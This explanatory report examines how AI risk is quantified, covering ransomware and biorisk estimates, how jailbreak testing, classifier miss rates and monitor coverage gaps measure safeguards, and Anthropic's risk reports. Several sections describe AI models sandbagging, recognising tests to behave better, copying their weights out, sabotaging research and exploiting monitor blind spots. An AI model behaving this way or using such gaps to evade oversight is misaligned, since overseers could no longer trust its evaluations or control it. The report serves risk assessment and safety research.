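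The 6.4% also comes from multiplying probabilities. SaferAI splits an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and the attack fails if any step fails. For example, SaferAI gives a gang that has broken into one computer a 65% chance of spreading through the network, and then a 90% chance of collecting the company's data. It estimates each probability given that the attacker has completed the previous step, so it doesn't treat the steps as independent.

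Even the figures without AI rest on limited data, since criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Two sources put the share of victims who pay at about 30%, while a third source found that 56% had paid and got their data back. The researchers therefore checked whether their results were plausible. Their figures imply that each gang member takes in $210,000 a year before costs, and that all ransomware gangs together take in about $600 million. Recorded ransom payments in 2024 came to $813 million, so the estimated total is at least the right order of magnitude.

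The next step, which connects the model to AI, has no such check. SaferAI used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. SaferAI ranked the tasks by difficulty, chose five from each benchmark, and asked experts questions of this form: if an AI system can do every task up to this one, how likely is a gang with full access to it to complete this step of the attack?

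Some of these connections are weak. The researchers linked the size of the ransom to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, but they acknowledge that both benchmarks probably have little to do with ransoms. They also assumed that defenders do not respond to the new attacks.

The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others, with a probability distribution for each. The number of gangs, their chances of success at each step and the damage all depend on the benchmark scores. As in the banks' loss models, a computer then runs many thousands of simulations, though here the distributions come largely from expert opinion rather than recorded losses. Each run uses a single expert's estimates throughout, so disagreement between experts widens the final range.

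### Nine experts and five imitations

SaferAI got its estimates for small-company ransomware from a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cyber security experts it approached agreed to take part. For each of 50 combinations of risk factor and benchmark task, each expert had to give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

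Some answers were careless. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they overlooked the figure without AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts who disagreed with the group should also have widened their ranges, unless they had good reason to trust their own view, but some hardly widened theirs.

A different check was more encouraging. The researchers sent 12 probabilities to an expert reviewer after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can spot a badly wrong figure, though the check involved only one expert, and spotting such errors is easier than making accurate estimates.

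For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts. Only the small-company ransomware scenario allows a comparison with human experts. There, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so the human experts expected AI to increase the total risk by much more, in places by over ten times as much. Eight of the nine results therefore depend on a method that gave far lower estimates than people did in the one scenario where the two could be compared.

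### What the nine models produced

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than when they had no AI. The increase was largest for the amateur with the false invoices, because AI was already good at writing convincing personal emails. Expected damage was higher still if the AI could do every benchmark task.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts' rationale was that unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the reduction came from how they expressed uncertainty. The estimates without AI had wide, lopsided ranges with a small chance of very high values, and the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges. Removing the highest values lowers the average even if the most likely value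 stays the same.

For small-company ransomware, the simulated experts' estimates imply these levels of yearly damage:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to do every benchmark task used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, while the most likely values in the two rows differ by only about a factor of two. However, the comparison between rows may be more reliable than either row alone. If there are 20 gangs instead of ten, both rows are too low by the same factor and the ratio between them is still right. SaferAI recommends using the results to compare and prioritise risks, and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

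The first row is also out of date, since Gemini 4 Argon is probably closer to the second.

All nine models assume that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of, so they estimate inherent risk. The researchers suggest that a later version could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. This would give an estimate of residual risk, if someone could measure that probability.

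### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The clearest published estimates of a risk with and without safeguards come from biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change if AI systems reached certain levels of ability.

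| Situation | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The right starting point for the reduction to 0.4% is 1.25%, because the 1.5% figure belongs to a different scenario. The safeguards therefore remove about two-thirds of the total risk, or nearly nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

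An AI developer could not attribute all of this to its own safeguards. The experts were asked to imagine that leading models stayed proprietary and were protected against jailbreaks, and that major economies required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Screening would stop some attackers whether or not they used AI, and requiring it is up to governments. The figures also cover the whole world rather than any one company's model.

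OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists in April 2025, within months of the survey, although most of the experts had thought AI would not do so until after 2030.

### A laboratory test of the forecasts

Passing a written test on virology is different from working with cells and DNA by hand. Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the practical skill in a randomised trial with 153 novices, run by the non-profit Active Site. For eight weeks, the participants tried to complete laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. Some of those models had their biological safeguards removed, which makes the trial especially relevant to inherent risk.

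The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a virus. About four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with about five in the group without it (6.6%). Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

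The trial was small, but it still constrains Righetti's model. A rough calculation from the two success rates suggests that AI changed the rate of completing all three tasks by somewhere between a 10-percentage-point decrease and a 7-point increase. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of Righetti's threshold of a 10-point increase, though the trial's participants were not all science graduates and did not have to make influenza.

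In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast among 77 forecasters was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, predicting 8% and 16%. The ranking is uncertain because the groups were small.

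Experts thus underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory. An assessor could adjust for errors that were always in the same direction, but these were not.

Before seeing the results, the same forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers covered a factor of 200. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, nine raised theirs, and the median fell to 0.2%. The answers also moved much closer together, perhaps because the trial had settled some of the disagreement, but the forecasters had also seen each other's estimates, which could have had the same effect.

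The 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, whose experts said the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched a top team of virologists. AI had already done this when Parry and colleagues ran their survey, which also counted slightly more kinds of outbreak. Yet the median answer was the same 0.3% that the earlier experts gave with no conditions. Different people answered, which may explain some of the gap. People may also react strongly to an ability when they are asked to imagine it, and much less once it exists and no disaster has followed. In that case the 1.5% was too high, and the 1.25% estimated for AI without safeguards may have been too.

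The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. If 25% of novices in a repeat succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%.

Newer evidence of large effects mostly concerns written work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with PhD-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a biological catastrophe when they had its model Claude Mythos Preview, and 0.37 when they had only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. How much this adds to the risk depends on whether would-be attackers fail mainly at planning or at laboratory work. For people with some training,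 trials in a real laboratory would be the best way to find out.

### Misalignment has no base rate

Assessors of misalignment risk cannot start from attacks that predate AI, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims.

A developer can still estimate some parts of the risk. It knows roughly how many copies of a model are running and what they have access to. It can also test whether the model is capable of, for example, copying its own weights to an outside computer. If the model clearly can't, the risk from that route is low whatever the model's aims are. If it can, the estimate depends on how often the model would try, and there is no data on that.

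Testers can put a model in simulated situations where it would gain by misbehaving, and count how often it does. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them. The tests will show a rate of one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the measured rate will be zero, as it would be for a much more dangerous model that also recognised every test. Correcting the figure requires knowing how many tests the model recognised, which its output might not reveal. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a capability test.

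An average rate would be a poor guide even if testers could measure it. A million copies of a model share the same weights, so they don't make decisions independently, as ten ransomware gangs do. A situation that leads one copy to misbehave may lead all of them to misbehave at once, which is again the problem of common-cause failure.

Developers can count minor incidents, such as an AI agent getting round a restriction to finish its task. These incidents are useful warnings, but estimating the chance of a catastrophe from them means extrapolating even further than the banks did, from much less data.

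### What the numbers are good for

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list the field's unsolved problems, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of the paper's writers work for SaferAI, so their doubts carry some weight. They write that there is no consensus on what good AI risk modelling looks like, although the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods. Nobody can list in advance the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, as nuclear engineers usually can for a reactor, because people use the system for almost anything and its errors may not be visible in its answers. They also think it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts.

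A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Nobody can check this for a yearly risk of 0.3%. Even if the true risk were 1.5%, there would be a 22% chance of no such epidemic in a century. The forecasts that people could check, on the virology test and the laboratory trial, were mostly poor.

Numbers can hide this weakness. SaferAI's most likely figure for ransomware with the AI of 2025 appears in its results as $103,297,672.4354, in the middle of a range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The extra digits are just unrounded computer output, but a reader who sees only the central figure, even rounded to $103 million, will take it for a measurement.

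Splitting a risk into steps doesn't necessarily make the total more accurate either. Experts find narrow questions easier, and a narrow question is more likely to match something a benchmark measures. But as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out, a list of steps leaves out some ways an attack could succeed, which an expert might have allowed for in an overall judgement. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate different steps, so the product of their estimates doesn't correspond to any possible attack.

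The best argument for numbers is that they make mistakes easier to find. Righetti's model is available online as a calculator, so a reader who thinks graduates would be no more willing to attack with AI than without it can change that figure and see how the estimate changes. Nobody can do this with a statement like "the model poses a low risk". People can also notice when a number turns out to be wrong, at least for common harms. If a risk model predicts that ransomware damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't rise at all, something in the risk model needs fixing.

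Changing one assumption at a time, known as sensitivity analysis, also shows which evidence would be worth collecting. In SaferAI's models, no single factor accounts for most of the uncertainty, so better data on the number of gangs alone would not narrow the range much. In Righetti's, the share of graduates who could make a virus has a large effect on the estimate, and a laboratory trial can measure that share.

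Assessors could keep these benefits without the false precision by reporting broad bands. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose method Jackson and colleagues describe, ask assessors to place each risk in a band that may cover a factor of ten or more, and to record the assumptions behind it. Even such bands would be too narrow for the epidemic forecasts, since the middle half of the first survey's answers would have spanned at least three of them.

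## Can the effect of AI safeguards be measured?

SaferAI's models lack an estimate of the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Developers publish three related kinds of figures: how often a model refuses harmful requests, how often a classifier misses them, and how long testers need to defeat a safeguard. None of these measures the share of risk that a safeguard removes, and using them to estimate that share requires assumptions about attackers that are mostly guesswork.

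### Refusal rates

A refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines or answers harmlessly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives several for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Jailbreak attempts, severe biology | 10.3% | 98.2% |
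| Jailbreak attempts, cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Requests chosen by SecureBio, with safeguards on | 66.2% | 82.9% |

Astra did better than Sol on every test, but its failure rate ranged from 0.2% to 17.1%. The worst result came from the only one of these tests that included safeguards outside the model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, made its own list of requests that a model should refuse, so part of the difference may come from disagreement about what is dangerous. To work out how much risk Astra's refusals remove, an assessor would have to know which test's requests are most like those attackers make.

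Blocking rates for classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations, vary in the same way. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company's classifiers blocked 64.6% of one public set of questions, 72.3% of another, and every question from an internal trial about planning a biological attack. The public sets deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions, which makes the two lower figures less alarming.

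An attacker whose request is refused can try again, so OpenAI also uses a stricter measure, which counts a success only if the model resists every one of a given number of attempts. This measure is closer to the chance that an attacker fails.

On the other hand, an answer that gets past the safeguards may be useless. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers, for usually stopping as soon as harmful text appears. Testers rarely find out whether anyone could use the text, or whether an ordinary web search would have helped as much.

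In a small trial, Anthropic asked 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The people using the model without safeguards wrote significantly better plans than the other two groups, whose results were similar. The jailbreak produced answers, but they seem to have helped little. With only eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks are equally unhelpful.

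### Misses and false alarms

A classifier's miss rate is the share of harmful conversations it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it blocks. Developers can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

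Developers can estimate false alarms from real use, because nearly all real conversations are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers that flagged 0.05% of requests in a trial run on a month of real traffic.

Real traffic shows almost nothing about how many attacks a classifier misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million conversations include ten attacks. A classifier that blocks 490 harmless conversations would have a refusal rate of 0.050% if it also caught all ten attacks, and 0.049% if it caught none. Developers therefore measure misses on attacks made by testers, and the result applies only to similar attacks.

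### Hours of testing

The time testers need to get past safeguards is closer to what an attacker would face. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared two leading systems released six months apart. It reported how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works on most harmful requests in that field. The first system took 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded model. These findings are less reassuring than the results of Anthropic's trial.

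Cunningham and colleagues report a much larger exercise, in which testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability in the newest classifiers, after 30 hours of work, and nobody got answers to all eight questions. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

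Testers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation of classifiers, a rate nearly four times as high. The difference is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. At the old rate, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, so even if the new classifiers were no better, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Even if we knew exactly how many hours it takes to find a jailbreak, we still wouldn't know how much the safeguards reduce risk, because that depends on the attackers. Raising the time from 10 minutes to seven hours stops most people who would give up after an hour, but hardly anyone who is prepared to spend a month. An attacker who can copy somebody else's jailbreak doesn't need to spend the seven hours.

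### Testing controls singly and together

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes how its members test their safeguards. A test of a single control might measure a classifier's recall (the share of harmful requests it catches) and its precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful). Another might check whether a model still refuses a harmful request after testers reword it. Developers can run such tests early and use them to find which component is weak.

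Testing the whole system gives a better idea of how it will behave in use than testing its components separately. It shows how often controls fail at the same time, and can expose weaknesses that arise only when components run together. For these tests, developers use their own safety teams, outside specialists, academics with special access, and bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a flaw.

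Under "Modeling Residual Risk", the Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to turn these results into risk estimates. They model how much the safeguards reduce risk compared with an unguarded system. They use test data on the effort needed to beat the safeguards, and experts' estimates of how many adversaries there are, what resources they have and how long they would keep trying. The Forum doesn't recommend a particular formula.

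### From testers' hours to yearly harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind for a hypothetical developer. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice attacker would need to ask. Testers then try to get answers from the guarded model, and the developer records how many requests each tester has got the model to fulfil over time. If a tester does something that would get a real user banned, the developer adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team has measured. Fitting a curve to the results gives *E*(*r*), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

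The method treats this time as a delay. An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests without safeguards, and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them. The attacker is equally likely to have succeeded at either point:

guarded chance at (*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) days = unguarded chance at *r*/*Q* days

Some attackers give up before they reach the later date, and this is how the safeguards reduce harm. The expected harm per year is:

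harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers.

As an invented example, suppose that ten novices a year try to close a hospital and that each closure costs £20 million. Five of the novices give up after 30 days and the other five after 90. The test results imply that the safeguards make every stage take three times as long, so an attacker gets as far in 90 days with a guarded model as in 30 days with an unguarded one.

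| | No AI | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in 30 days | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success in 90 days | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| Expected harm per year | £0.55 million | £5 million | £1.1 million |

The safeguards remove 78% of the total risk. They reduce the harm that AI adds, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, from £4.45 million to £0.55 million.

The 78% reduction depends on how long the attackers persist as well as on the safeguards. The same safeguards would remove 90% of the risk if all ten attackers gave up after 30 days, but 75% if all ten kept going for 90 days. A red team can't tell the developer which kind of attacker to expect.

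Of the seven inputs, only *E*(*r*) comes from testing the safeguards. Experts estimate four of the others directly: the number of attempts, the damage, how long attackers persist, and their chance of success without AI. They use capability tests to help estimate the other two, the number of requests per day and the chance of success with an unguarded model. *E*(*r*) also involves judgement, because experts choose the requests and account for illegal ways of getting round a ban, which testers can't try.

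Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation and admit that some are false, although they think a developer could make all of them cautious. One assumption is that attempts are independent. This fails if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, because the delay then disappears for every attacker at once.

They therefore simulate what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the yearly risk passes the developer's limit after three months, because attackers still need time to finish their work. The developer keeps testing after release. If it predicts from these tests that risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

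Neither period comes from data. The three-month period depends on the example figures, and the one-month period is an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer would need. A month would be far too long if an attacker needed only a few days of help, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem unresolved. They describe the calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The calculation is still more useful than a refusal rate alone, because critics can see which judgements to dispute and the developer has decided in advance what would make it act.

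In 2025, Anthropic wrote that the risk of AI-assisted weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". But it predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. People could check this prediction by searching for such jailbreaks.

Even if the prediction is right, the safeguards might remove less than 80% to 90% of the risk. Anthropic assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The attacker might save questions for the days when a jailbreak works, and lose little besides some time.

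### Testers are not attackers

Some tests challenge the safeguards more than real attackers would. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect adversaries to have. OpenAI let its internal testers see Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' policies. It let four outside companies see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and none of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with cyber attacks, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

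A released model faces far more people than any test does, and only one of them has to find a jailbreak and publish it for others to use it. In an early study of Anthropic's classifiers, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later held a public challenge with a different version of the classifiers and different criteria for success. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight, after an average of 50 hours. Cunningham and colleagues reported a similar pattern with one of their intermediate systems. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks, but experts outside it later did.

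The organisers' instructions also affect the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the type of harm testers look for can shift the results about as much as changing the model. Testers may report few cyber problems because nobody asked them to look for any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model can use. It warns that finding no problems doesn't mean the risk is low. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern about trials like Anthropic's, whose results depend on the participants, the time allowed and the choice of tasks.

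### Results go out of date

Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its largest tests had used earlier classifiers. The ones it released were smaller and were designed to raise fewer false alarms, so they might have been easier to bypass. It also expected attackers to adapt as this kind of safeguard became more common.

A model's score on a jailbreak test depends partly on when the attacks were developed and against which models. In OpenAI's tests, Sol refused only 10.3% of the severe biology attempts, but a low score was expected because OpenAI had built the test from attacks designed to beat its earlier models. Astra's score of 98.2% may be too high, because nobody designed those attacks to beat Astra. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of them from an attacking program that it hadn't used to generate training data. Even so, the risk over the coming year depends on how well Astra resists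 attacks that people develop against it.

An existing safeguard can also work less well on a new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning is less reliable with Astra than with Sol.

Repairing a classifier quickly limits the damage from new attacks. Anthropic reported that it could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although deploying it might take days. Frequent repairs also mean that the classifier in use soon differs from the one that testers spent thousands of hours attacking.

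### Shared blind spots

Controls built on similar models may miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues looked for this in about 7,000 exchanges that testers had produced. They compared two classifiers made from language models with a *probe*, a much simpler classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. The two language-model classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly than the probe and the larger language-model classifier did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model classifiers.

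OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is sensible, although Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures.

Some controls depend on each other by design. To save computing power, Anthropic's newest system runs a lightweight check on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a more compute-intensive classifier. OpenAI's misuse monitor also has two tiers. Suppose the first check flags 99% of attacks and the second blocks 95% of those. Together they block about 94% and miss about 6%. An assessor who multiplied the two miss rates, 1% and 5%, would estimate that only 0.05% of attacks get through. That is about 120 times too low, because the second check never receives the attacks that the first one missed.

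### Coverage in use

Even a well-designed safeguard can fail to run on everything it should cover. OpenAI uses a monitor to check Astra for actions its user didn't authorise. It doesn't apply this monitor to one of its programming interfaces, on the grounds that the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In another interface, the monitor can send alerts about some requests but can't automatically pause the conversation.

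Anthropic exempts some customers from its classifiers after vetting them. Its 2025 report also considers what happens if the classifiers stop running while the model keeps answering, and treats this as worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available.

Protection also varies by subject and company. AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biological misuse, and that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. Evaluators therefore can't apply a risk reduction measured for biological misuse to cyber attacks, or to another company's model, even if the two companies describe similar safeguards.

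Coverage should be the easiest of these gaps to measure. A developer can compare the number of conversations its model handled with the number its classifiers screened, which might reveal a failure like Anthropic's inactive classifiers. It can also send known attacks through the product that customers use, since testing a separate copy won't show whether the safeguards on that product are active.

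## What have AI developers' published risk ratings said, and how have they held up?

Anthropic has published the fullest series of risk ratings and has publicly corrected one of them. In February 2026, it rated the risk of its models helping somebody produce an existing type of chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised that rating to "low", because classifiers it had counted among its safeguards had not been running on about 50,000 people's conversations. Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's ratings, but often not with its reasons.

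### Three reports in ten months

Anthropic started with a pilot report on one risk, sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. Anthropic finished the main draft on 20 August and published the report on 28 October, so most of the evidence was at least two months old when it came out.

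The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) added three more risks. For each, Anthropic considered both the marginal risk of its own systems, compared with other developers' systems, and what it calls the absolute risk, which is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Absolute risk is a useful second measure because a competitor's careless release can't lower it.

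The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period up to 15 July. It treats the two weapons risks together and replaces sabotage with "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

| Risk | October 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or misalignment | Very low, but not fully negligible | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Not covered | Very low | Low |
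| Chemical and biological weapons | Not covered | Existing types: very low but not negligible. Novel types: low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, but not negligible |

Every risk rated "very low" in February was rated "low" by August. The ratings don't show how much the risk had risen. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the terms have strict definitions and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

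The thresholds also changed between the two editions. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to be a model that could "significantly help" certain attackers, and is now one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic thinks its models may already give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold, so they might have crossed the old one. There may be good reasons for the change, but a reader who sees "below the threshold" in both editions could easily think the two statements mean the same thing.

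Anthropic did use numbers in one place, to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a novel weapon. It gave each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing such a weapon, and each weapon a 5% to 20% chance of being used within a decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each attacker. Mowshowitz reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which match the total for ten such attackers.

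The top of this range is 400 times the bottom and may be too high to call "low". Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, so even a chance of 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, would mean about twice that expected damage.

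### August's argument about misalignment

The August edition contains Anthropic's most systematic attempt at a residual risk estimate, for Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It defines a single computation as misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the published principles on which Anthropic trains Claude. Honest mistakes don't count.

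Anthropic then lists eight ways misalignment could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, plant a flaw in code for a later model to use, or copy itself to an outside computer. Anthropic calls misalignment "severe" if it could contribute to any of the eight.

The argument divides the risk by type of misalignment. Some misalignment is already known, because Anthropic has seen examples of it. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, meaning that it affects the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in situations narrow enough for testers to miss. For each type, Anthropic uses the same formula:

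risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it exists × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

The total is the sum of the three results. This is a sound way to organise the problem, and it resembles the multiplication in the hospital example. But Anthropic fills in the formula with words instead of numbers. It considers known misalignment unlikely to do much harm and likely to be mitigated. It thinks unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist, and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it does. For unknown context-dependent misalignment, it combines the first two factors into a single claim that the expected harm is low, and again thinks mitigation is likely.

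### Two readings of the same words

The table below replaces these words with two sets of invented numbers. Harm is the chance that the misalignment would cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened, so each result is the chance of a catastrophe. The three figures in each calculation are in the same order as in the formula.

| Type of misalignment | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.01% × 10% = 0.001% | 100% × 1% × 30% = 0.3% |
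| Unknown and pervasive | 0.1% × 10% × 30% = 0.003% | 5% × 50% × 40% = 1% |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 1% × 1% × 10% = 0.001% | 20% × 5% × 30% = 0.3% |
| Total | 0.005% | 1.6% |

The first total is 1 in 20,000 and the second is about 1 in 60, which is 320 times higher. No single factor in the second reading looks alarming, but the totals differ this much because several modest differences multiply. Most people would call the first total very low, but few would say that of a 1 in 60 chance of catastrophe. Yet the second reading is a reasonable interpretation of the words. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the official scale for American intelligence analysts, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 5% to 20% and "likely" as 55% to 80%.

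In both readings, more than half of the total comes from unknown pervasive misalignment, the type that Anthropic is most confident doesn't exist. It would probably do a lot of harm if it did exist, although Anthropic doesn't rate how much. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone would mitigate it, since Anthropic's checks would already have missed it. Raising this type's unmitigated share to 90% would roughly double the total in either reading.

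Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining four arguments, none of which supports that rating alone. It thinks experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests each make unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely". It thinks experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, and a review of how the company trained these models, each make such misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

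Suppose we start from even odds, and each "unlikely" divides the odds by five and each "somewhat unlikely" divides them by two. With two of each, the final odds are 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%, but only if the four arguments are independent. If they all assume that misalignment of this kind would have shown up by now, together they may lower the odds little further than the strongest one does alone, which is to 1 to 5, or a probability of about 17%.

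Anthropic states an assumption of this kind in its first claim, that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A model with such capabilities could plan or act against its developer's wishes without leaving evidence the developer would notice. Much of the remaining argument treats the lack of evidence for severe misalignment as a sign that the models aren't severely misaligned, and this inference holds only if the first claim is true. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first one did.

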